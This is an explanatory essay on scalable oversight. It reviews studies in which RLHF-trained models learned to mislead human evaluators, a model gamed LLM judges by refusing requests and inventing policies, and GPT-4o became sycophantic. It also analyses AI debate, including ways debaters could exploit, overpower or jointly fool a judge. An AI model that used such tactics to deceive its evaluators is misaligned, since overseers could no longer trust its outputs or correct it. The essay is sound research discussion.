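In the best-known experiment with human judges, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They used two reward models for the story questions. One was a general model trained on the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot comparison site, and the other imitated human verdicts on this kind of question. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

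The researchers then paid 35 people with reading experience and 10 programming students to evaluate answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the story, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False acceptance rate before and after |
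|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reuses the result, puts the change at −1.8 for the general reward model.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the wrong programs now tended to pass every test an evaluator thought of, and their tangled structure made it hard to find the error by reading. In the story task, Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

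A team that has trained a model on a bad metric can usually tell by reading a few outputs. Wen and colleagues argue that this check may fail when the metric is human judgment, because the developers are people too, and training has favoured errors that people miss.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training program cut the stories off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story text. When they included the full stories in both the training examples and the reward model's input, used a newer base model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. They redid only the version with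 the general reward model, and they didn't repeat the human evaluations.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They also said that training software often cuts off long inputs.

The critique removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models by default. A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its reward only by sounding more convincing, but a model that can find it may earn the most reward by answering correctly. The critique does less to weaken the result about the evaluators, who did have the stories and still accepted far more wrong answers than before. If the team had measured only approval, it would have recorded an improvement.

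The critics also noticed that when they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues had not known that the model they published as their starting point chose B in 88.5% of cases. Counting the letters reveals this pattern immediately, however convincing the model's arguments are.

Later work found the same gap between ratings and content. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a shopping task, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

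### An unsure judge and a confident one

A judge who can't tell whether an answer is right leaves signs of uncertainty. An evaluator of the valve summary may write that the appendix was too long to check, two evaluators may disagree, or an AI judge asked eight times may give different verdicts. Any of these gives the overseers a reason to look more closely.

Doubt also does less damage in training than confident error. If the evaluators in RLHF are guessing, they choose each answer half the time, so both earn the same reward and training favours neither. If they all prefer the false answer, it earns the higher reward, so training pushes the model towards it, and there is no disagreement among the evaluators to reveal the error.

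Training tends to turn visible failures into silent ones. An answer that leaves the judge unsure gets a middling reward, and a version that settles the judge's doubts gets a higher one. That version can settle the doubts either by correcting the error or by making it harder to see, and a judge who cannot tell the two apart rewards them equally.

Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators how confident they were, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. After the model was trained, the evaluators marked more of its wrong story answers as correct with full confidence. For the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that such problems are hard. These figures are rough, since the payment scheme for the programs discouraged evaluators from answering 50%. They still suggest that re-examining only the cases where the judge hesitates is a limited safeguard. For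 example, a rule that sent every score below 0.7 to a person would have missed the sum that came to 31.

### When every check shares the same weakness

A persuaded judge's mistake stays hidden only if two other conditions hold. Every check the overseers use must depend on a person or model that the same output also convinces, and the claim's consequences must arrive too late to help, or never. If either condition fails, the overseers can still find out that the judge was wrong.

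In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a set of checks all failed together. They trained a Llama model from Meta against a small judge that reasons before scoring, then evaluated it with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, which gave it very high scores. So did GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, the model beat a Google model about 90% of the time in creative writing and ranked above several leading systems.

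The model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. The larger judge's instructions already included a rule against such tricks. All three automated measures indicated that training had succeeded, although two of the judges had played no direct part in rewarding the model. The researchers discovered the trick by reading the outputs. Anyone who had asked for a story would have noticed that they got a refusal instead, so only other language models missed the failure.

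It is still uncertain how often an error that fools one judge will fool another. Zhou took wrong answers that a model had learned to get accepted when it judged its own work, and showed them to judges from other model families. The Gemma judge's false acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%, but the Llama judge's rose only from 48% to 57%. The original judge also rejected nearly all of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own solution first. Wang found that errors learned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and errors learned against the two larger Qwen judges transferred only partly. Both studies used short arithmetic problems, so they are weak evidence about judges reading a policy report.

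Even a mediocre independent check is likely to find errors when they are common. At the end of Wang's run with the three-billion-parameter judge, at least 73% of the accepted answers were wrong. Someone who reads ten of them and catches half of the errors has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 were wrong, the same reader would have about a 0.5% chance, so rare errors can escape a check that works. Widespread errors stay hidden only if the check fails almost every time.

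OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a widespread failure in April 2025, in which users' verdicts helped both to train a model and to evaluate it. An update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and measured these same ratings, among other things. The users liked the new version, and the company's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the ratings and test results were positive.

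The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began to withdraw it on Monday. The metrics had not revealed the problem, but testers had sensed it and said so, and millions of users soon had the chance to see it too. An outsider can easily recognise flattery in a conversation, but it takes an engineer several weeks to recognise that a leak is 100 times likelier than a report says.

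Sometimes an independent check is available but nobody does it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the only way to distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that merely looks sourced is to look up the references, a step the usual process of collecting human preferences leaves out. Any librarian could expose an invented article, but until someone checks, it earns the same reward as a real one.

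### When the consequences come late

A bad outcome can reveal a failure without a second judge, as when a footbridge buckles in its first test. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when evaluators rate advice before seeing its consequences. They built a shopping assistant that could see each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another from ratings given after the evaluator had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the required resolution. An AI model played the customer during training, and 200 people then tried the trained assistants.

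At the end of the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After the researchers told buyers whether their purchase met the requirement, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. On a scale where a suitable purchase scores up to 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, customers of the first version averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had bought nothing.

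A shop learns of this failure within days, when customers return their televisions (64% of the first version's buyers regretted their purchase, against 23% of the second's). The failure goes unnoticed only between the rating and the return, but that is long enough to affect training. A developer who collects ratings at the end of each conversation will have updated the model before the first television is returned. The returns can improve training only if someone connects them to the conversations and feeds the result back to the model.

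How long a failure goes unnoticed therefore depends heavily on the task. It should be found quickly in programs with thorough tests, in arithmetic, and in designs that someone will build and load within the month. The appendix already contradicts the false sentence in the valve summary, so anyone who reads both could catch the error today. If no one opens the appendix, the next evidence may be a valve that sticks on a cold night, and the investigators may never trace the fault to the summary.

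The risk assessment for the same site meets both conditions for a failure to go unnoticed. Everyone who signed it had read the same argument, and years without a leak would be little evidence that it was right. Forecasts about distant events are similar, as are assurances that a new AI system will behave well in situations nobody has tried. These are the questions overseers would most like to hand to a more capable system, and the ones on which premise 3 is closest to being true.

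## Debate: can an opponent expose the falsehood?

In a debate, the people who signed the chemical site's risk assessment would also have heard from an equally able opponent, rewarded only for persuading them that the author was wrong. Debate is the most direct reply to premise 2, that a capable system can convince the judge of falsehoods. It works only if exposing a falsehood to that judge is easier than making it convincing.

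### The rules

The game Irving and colleagues proposed is zero-sum, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. The two debaters are normally copies of one model, which learns by playing both sides. This method, called self-play, has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The Alaska debater then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Because the judge could have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three, the debate ends only when one side resigns, however confident the judge is.

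A debater that changes its answer loses. If the Alaska debater had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, the Bali debater would have won, because its answer had already beaten Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's claims to win, however many the opponent made. In competitive debates between people, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving points unanswered. Irving and colleagues concede that judges may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one refutation. A judge persuaded by one of a debater's points may still believe it after the opponent has shown another to be misleading.

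Neither debater has to lie. Both may give the same answer or argue that nobody can settle the question. Irving and colleagues hope both will learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### Why one line of argument can stand for all of them

The arguments for and against an answer form a tree. Each claim has several possible objections, each objection has several replies, and the tree soon becomes too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through it. The judge can learn about the rest of the tree from that path because each debater chose its moves knowing the alternatives.

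Go works the same way. An amateur can't tell which of two professional moves is better, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. The loser would have played a better reply earlier if they had seen one, so this one game is evidence about all the games the players avoided.

A counting problem shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 1,024, and the judge can add and can test single numbers but has no time to test them all. The right answer is 172. A lying debater says 173, and the rules require it to give a count for each half of the range. It claims 97 primes below 512 and 76 above. The opponent knows that the upper half contains only 75, so it challenges that half. The liar then has to split the upper half in two and give a count for each part, and the opponent again challenges a false count. After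 ten halvings in total, they reach a single number, such as 777, that the liar has to call prime. The judge finds that 777 is divisible by 3, and the opponent wins. For all the numbers up to a trillion, the debate would take only about 40 halvings.

Irving and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Let q be the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the statements that the debaters make in turn, and H the judge, which they model as a fast algorithm that answers yes or no. The first debater can force a win if

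∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes.

A debate settles a question as yes if the first debater can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of the opponent's replies, that makes the judge answer yes. By the theorem, debates of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if the computation takes exponentially long. With a single adviser instead of two debaters, the same kind of judge can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found.

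The 2018 paper also reported a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image. Between them, they showed six pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. Its errors with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate mostly exploited a weakness in the judge by passing the digit off as an 8 or a 9.

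### What a single mistake by the judge can do

The theorem assumes that the judge applies the right rule without error, so nobody can flatter or confuse the judge. It therefore shows how far a reliable judge's supervision could reach, but not whether people are reliable judges. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say the rest is an empirical question.

The prime-counting debate can fail if the assumption is even slightly wrong. Suppose the judge believes that 777 is prime but is right about every other number below 1,024. Anyone who tested the judge on random numbers in that range would find it more than 99.9% accurate. Yet a debater can falsely claim that there are 173 primes below 1,024 and beat a perfect opponent, by always placing the extra prime in the half that contains 777. The opponent follows the false count through ten halvings and reaches 777, which the judge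 wrongly accepts as prime. A debater that gave the true count would lose, because its opponent could lead the judge to the same number.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Even if ε is tiny among the questions people usually face, trained debaters may bring mostly questions the judge gets wrong. Developers can see which questions the debaters bring, but they don't necessarily know the right answers.

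The post proposes to fix this by letting the opponent overrule the judge on up to a share ε of questions and substitute any answer. The other debater can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge made that many errors, on any of the questions. In the prime-counting debate, an opponent that could change the verdict on one number would defeat any exact count, but not a claim that there are between 160 and 180 primes.

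Not every question allows such a margin. A commenter gave the example of whether a given computer program will ever stop. The opponent could use its whole allowance on the few questions about that program. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without ground truth. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers, and that developers could otherwise raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. But this finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

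Debate therefore answers the objection only if misleading this judge is harder than exposing the attempt, on the questions the debaters choose to bring. Buhl and colleagues say that debate still needs good human input, among other things, before it can solve the part of alignment they assign to it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found such errors in a test of 369 human judges. Rhetorical tricks moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

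### When lying pays

The assumption can be written as a number. Let p be the chance that a truthful debater beats a lying one, and suppose that two truthful debaters, or two lying ones, each win half the time. A debater's chance of winning is then:

| Debater's strategy | Against a truthful opponent | Against a lying opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1/2 | p |
| Lie | 1 − p | 1/2 |

In both columns, telling the truth instead of lying changes a debater's chance of winning by p − 1/2. If p is 0.7, honesty raises that chance by 20 percentage points, so training favours it. If p is 0.45, honesty lowers it by 5 points, and both debaters learn to lie. This incentive is the same however common lying already is, so debaters that have started to lie will not return to honesty by themselves. Even a small advantage for lying can make it the norm if training continues for long enough.

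A team can't tell from the win rate alone whether a model has learned to tell the truth or to lie in debates. A model that plays against itself wins half of its debates in either case.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that a stable win rate doesn't show whether the debaters are still learning, since both may be changing at once. They therefore matched each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The debaters improved at first and seemed to stop improving after roughly 40% of the run. This comparison measures only skill at winning, so Kenton and colleagues needed an answer key to find out whether the debaters were also getting better at mathematics.

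A single value of p can also be misleading, because the advantage of truth varies with the question. Suppose p is 0.85 on 90% of questions and 0.3 on the other 10%. The average is about 0.8, which looks reassuring, but a debater that can distinguish the two kinds of question does best by telling the truth on the 90% and lying on the other 10%.

Measuring p properly is also difficult. Most experiments assign one debater a wrong answer and count its defence of that answer as lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects that lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Since models are more persuasive when they believe their own side, as the title indicates, an experiment that ignores belief may misjudge how well a deliberate lie would do. Debate also can't correct a mistake that both debaters believe, since neither has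 any reason to challenge it.

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, has become more doubtful that truth has an advantage in debate. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the advantage can fail even in theory, because a liar can build an argument so tangled that neither side can find the flaw.

Dividing the results by speaking order can sometimes reveal a problem that the overall win rate hides. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater learning to overpower the judge might begin to win every time it speaks first. If a model wins 95% of debates when it goes first and 5% when it goes second, its overall rate is still 50%, but the gap would be a warning sign. It would not be proof, because some games favour one position, as the digit experiment favoured the side that moved second. Dividing the results also would not reveal a trick that works equally well from both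 positions.

Irving and colleagues also propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has not settled the question. However, a judge who has settled on a falsehood would pass this check.

### A critic that wins too often

In the debates that Kenton and colleagues studied, one copy of the model, the generator, solves a mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution. If the judge were perfect and the critic always argued for rejection, the critic would win as often as the generator was wrong. A win rate far from the generator's error rate is therefore a warning that at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

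Kenton and colleagues saw such a warning in their early runs, when they put no limit on the length of a critique. The critic wrote more and more and was soon winning on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. For example, if the generator is right on 65 problems out of 100 and the critic wins 95, at most 35 of those wins are deserved, so the judge must have rejected at least 60 of the 65 correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues then limited the critic to 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind.

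Less extreme win rates are harder to interpret. Let e be the generator's error rate, f the judge's false acceptance rate and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Then

critic's win rate = e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × m.

If a critic wins 30% of the time, the generator may be wrong 30% of the time and the judge may make no mistakes. But the critic would also win 30% of the time if the generator were wrong half the time and the judge accepted 50% of the wrong answers and rejected 10% of the right ones. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing e, at least roughly. Kenton and colleagues knew e because their problems came with answers. A team using debate to assess policy reports would have to estimate it by checking a sample in some other way.

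The warning is also clearer when the critic wins almost every time, because that looks suspicious to anyone who thinks the generator is competent. If the critic almost never wins, the generator may have become very accurate, or it may have learned to talk the judge out of every criticism. The team hopes the generator is accurate, so it may not check for the other explanation.

### An attack that leaves no time for a reply

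Yudkowsky's comparison with computer security suggests that a judge might not be able to consider both sides before deciding. In a buffer overflow, the attacker gains control while the program is processing the input. If a passage of text could do the same to a judge, the opponent's warning would come too late for the judge to act on it.

Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to take over a human mind, so they recommend short statements. An attack would then need several of them, and the opponent could point it out before it was complete. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give this some support, since the AI lost its lead over champion debaters when it had to write short messages at a human pace. But a limit on length wouldn't help against a weakness that a single sentence could trigger.

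Another idea is to let a debater ask the judge to stop reading the opponent's statements. In an early online discussion of this idea, a commenter noticed that a debater about to lose would have every reason to raise a false alarm. The judge can't safely ask the accused debater for its side, because the reply might contain the attack. Another participant suggested that the judge stop reading whenever a debater raises the alarm, then pick the winner at random, giving that debater a 25% chance. The first commenter answered that this would reward attacks, because an attacker would still win 75% of the time after being caught.

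No other percentage solves the problem. Let q be the chance of winning that the rule gives to the debater that raises the alarm:

- If q is below one half, an attacker that is caught wins more often than it would in an even debate.
- If q is above one half, a debater in an even debate gains by raising a false alarm.
- If q is exactly one half, an attacker that is caught does no worse than in an even debate, and any debater that is behind can turn a likely defeat into a coin toss.

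The participant who had suggested the rule then retreated to a simpler position, that the judge should keep reading and the debater that suspects an attack should say what is wrong with the opponent's words. This works if it is easier to see through an attempt to confuse the judge than to carry one out. But debate started from that same assumption, which already presumes that the judge has no weaknesses like a buffer overflow. It is plausible for ordinary misleading arguments, which take time to work and leave something to criticise. Nobody has shown that it holds for every text that a very strong search might find.

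### Whether a judge can be led through any concept

The commenter who compared debate with Go worried more broadly that a search for winning arguments will also find the judge's weaknesses. A statement in a debate can change how the judge weighs everything after it, for example by making the other side seem dishonest, whereas a move in Go can't change how the score is counted.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. In debate, the opponent improves along with the speaker, so the speaker isn't training against a fixed opponent. But the judge never changed in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, so both debaters could have learned habits that worked only on that judge.

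Defenders of debate reply that a judge above some threshold of understanding can be led through any concept, one step at a time. For example, a debater might tell a judge from the year 1800 that he spent the afternoon playing a video game, while an opponent insists that he is lying. The opponent has to choose one claim to attack, perhaps that electricity exists, and the dispute narrows to a small experiment with static electricity that the judge can watch. The judge then has grounds for believing the debater without understanding how the game works, and the debater doesn't have to explain computers, television and the internet in full. Because the debate follows only one path through the complete explanation, this could work even if that explanation had more parts than there are atoms in the universe.

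Irving and colleagues make a similar point about a proof full of unfamiliar terms. If both debaters agree that an object is a left adjoint and that left adjoints are unique, a judge who has never heard of left adjoints can still conclude that the object is unique. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this and leave open whether people can judge such debates well.

A dog is clearly below the threshold for judging a debate on quantum physics, because it can't follow even one step. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report a threshold for AI judges as well, with debate improving on simpler methods only when the judge was capable enough. We don't know whether people are above the threshold for every concept that a much more capable system might use.

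A critic of the reply argued that even a decisive refutation may mean nothing to a judge who knows too little about the subject. In the critic's example, an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity for ever. You object that perpetual motion is impossible, and the inventor plugs in a lamp, which lights up. You could split your objection into smaller claims, such as that energy can't be created and that the box has no endless source of it, and let the inventor choose which to dispute. But this may not help if your boss has no idea what energy is. The defender answered that developers should keep the gap between judge and debaters small, for instance by using each generation of AI to help oversee the next. Debate would then depend on the earlier generations having turned out well.

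A judge who is able to understand the truth can still be misled. The threshold argument shows at most that there is a correct explanation the judge could follow. A false explanation may be shorter and closer to what the judge already believes. Suppose the false account takes two steps to explain and the true one takes ten. If the debate ends after five, only the liar will have finished its case. The truthful debater's best hope is to point out an error in the false account, which is often much quicker than explaining the true one.

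Irving and colleagues worry that a refutation may fail if it depends on a fact that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The truthful debater can try to prove the fact, but people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

### When both debaters fail together

An opponent is no help if it cooperates with the liar. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, because a debater that lets a lie pass gives up a chance to win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides when both are honest. They rejected this because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collect the reward by telling lies that agreed with each other. A debater could also try to tamper with the software to record a win for both sides. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but only while the original rules still applied.

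Two debaters can also fail together without cooperating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than people's, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. This correlation is hard to avoid in debate. Irving and colleagues want debaters of equal strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. The easiest way to match them is to use two copies of the same model, which are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

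Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily to refute. This would not expose an honest mistake that both copies share. If both have learned the same wrong failure rate for a type of valve, neither will dispute the figure of 1 in 10,000 in the chemical site's risk assessment. The judge, told that an able opponent would have attacked any weak point, will then trust the figure more than if there had been no debate.

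## What debate experiments show about misled judges

Researchers can measure whether an opposing debater protects a judge from falsehoods by holding debates on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The judge gives a verdict without seeing the answers, and the researchers count the mistakes. Between 2023 and 2026, these experiments moved from people arguing about short stories to models trained to argue.

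### Debates about a hidden text

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software verified as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although they saw only 3.5% of the story in the average debate.

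Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges questioning GPT-4 were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). They were about as accurate in GPT-4 debates (78%) as in GPT-4 consultancies (80%). Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that more skilled arguers make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, but the differences between the GPT-4 and human results were small enough to be chance.

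The researchers also told these judges the right answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes, which is help that overseers may not have. Even so, when judges of human debates were at least 95% sure of their verdict, they were wrong 12% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories but had language models do the arguing. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write several versions of each argument (16 in the main test) and asked a model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The judges' accuracy was:

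| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also ranked 20 debaters in a tournament. The AI judge was right more often when debaters were more persuasive. It was right less often when consultants were more persuasive, because selecting for convincing arguments gave the most help to consultants defending wrong answers. Developers can measure persuasiveness without an answer key by counting wins against a range of opponents. If accuracy always rose with persuasiveness, they could train debaters to win and expect judges to become more accurate.

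In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself about texts hidden from the judges. Judges became more accurate as a result, which earlier attempts at such training had not achieved.

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were unlikely to have prior opinions because they were judging claims about the plot of a story they hadn't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested claims about COVID-19 on people with differing beliefs about them. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, which made their errors harder to notice.

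### Why hidden text flatters debate

In the story experiments, the judge lacks information that either debater can supply by quoting the story. The software guarantees that quotations are genuine, so a liar can choose misleading passages but can't invent one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this guarantee, a debater could make up an entire alternative plot and the judge couldn't discover it. Much of the debaters' work is therefore searching for the right passage, which can settle a dispute without much argument.

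Khan and colleagues' AI judge did even better when it could read the full story, answering correctly 92.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% after a debate. Debate was a partial substitute for reading, which is useful when a document is too long to read. But the overseers of a very capable system may have every document and still not understand what it has done. Everyone who signed the chemical site's risk assessment could have had the full file. If the mistake is a bad assumption about how valves fail together, an opponent may have no line in the file to quote as proof.

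Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models took turns as judge.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it compared much less favorably with a judge answering alone. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, two judges did worse after reading a debate: Gemma 7B, the weakest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change.

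Consultancy is easy for debate to beat, because half of the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. A judge who could do well alone may do badly after hearing only from one of them. Beating consultancy therefore shows that two opposed advocates are better than one unreliable one, but not that they improve on the judge's own reasoning.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested letting the AI argue for the answer it preferred, which is closer to how a developer would use it. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the AI preferred the right answer 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judge was about as convinced by the AI's wrong answers as by its right ones. When the AI faced an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones it would have accepted in consultancy.

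This tradeoff can be worthwhile in training. If the judge approves nearly everything, the model gets rewarded for the mistakes it already makes and keeps making them. If the judge sometimes rejects good answers, the model learns more slowly, but it can still improve as long as good answers get higher rewards on average than bad ones.

Persuasiveness was also less closely linked to accuracy when the judge could see all the text. Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate on questions with hidden text, and there was no clear trend on the others. Neither choosing the most persuasive of four arguments nor adding rounds measurably changed accuracy.

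### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see both the problem and the proposed answer. In May 2026 they reported results on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. No model had to argue against its own view, so forced lies did not weaken consultancy.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong ones. Each score is high only if the judge finds most of the answers of that kind and seldom mislabels others as belonging to it. If 70% of the answers are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

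Elasky and colleagues also read the judges' written reasoning to see whether the judges had checked the answer themselves. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
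| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right answers the judge rejected. Developers need this improvement most, because a false acceptance rewards the model for a wrong answer.

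Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that held in those three pairings and failed in the other two. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, since otherwise it has nothing to add. The judge also has to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. Suppose a critic says that a program crashes when its input is an empty list. One judge may work through the program with an empty list to see whether it crashes. Another may only summarise the disagreement between the critic and the proposer, then choose whichever sounds more convincing. The gpt-oss judge behaved much more like the second judge once it had a critic.

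The study has only five pairings, and both conditions always hold or fail together, so it can't show which matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance in consultancy and cut the larger Qwen pairing's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The capability threshold for judges that Elasky and colleagues report comes from a June 2026 revision of this work, which added mathematics.

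When debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge was largely relying on the critic's ability, so the critic's limits also limited the judge. The critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. The proposer, the critic and probably the judge then agree, and the transcript contains no objection for an overseer to follow up.

A developer could test for these conditions before using debate. To measure whether the critic is better than the judge, the developer needs an answer key for at least a sample of similar questions. The developer can see whether the judge checks objections just by reading its reasoning, even on questions without a known answer.

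Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who read only the opening statements agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who read the whole debate. Debate in these experiments worked more like a second opinion than like the process Irving and colleagues had expected, in which debaters narrow a dispute over many turns until they reach a fact the judge can check.

### Training against a judge with and without a critic

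The objection to relying on a judge concerns training, which gives a model many thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Choosing the best of 16 arguments only weakly approximates this. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the most thorough test so far of whether debate still keeps the judge from being misled during such training.

The generator and the critic were copies of a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about 66% of the competition-style mathematics problems on its own. The generator started slightly below the judge's level but soon overtook it.

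For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The baseline had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution. The researchers kept the answer key out of both kinds of training and used it only for measurement. They also trained a third version with rewards from the answer key to see how much the model could learn from perfect feedback.

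| Reward during training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

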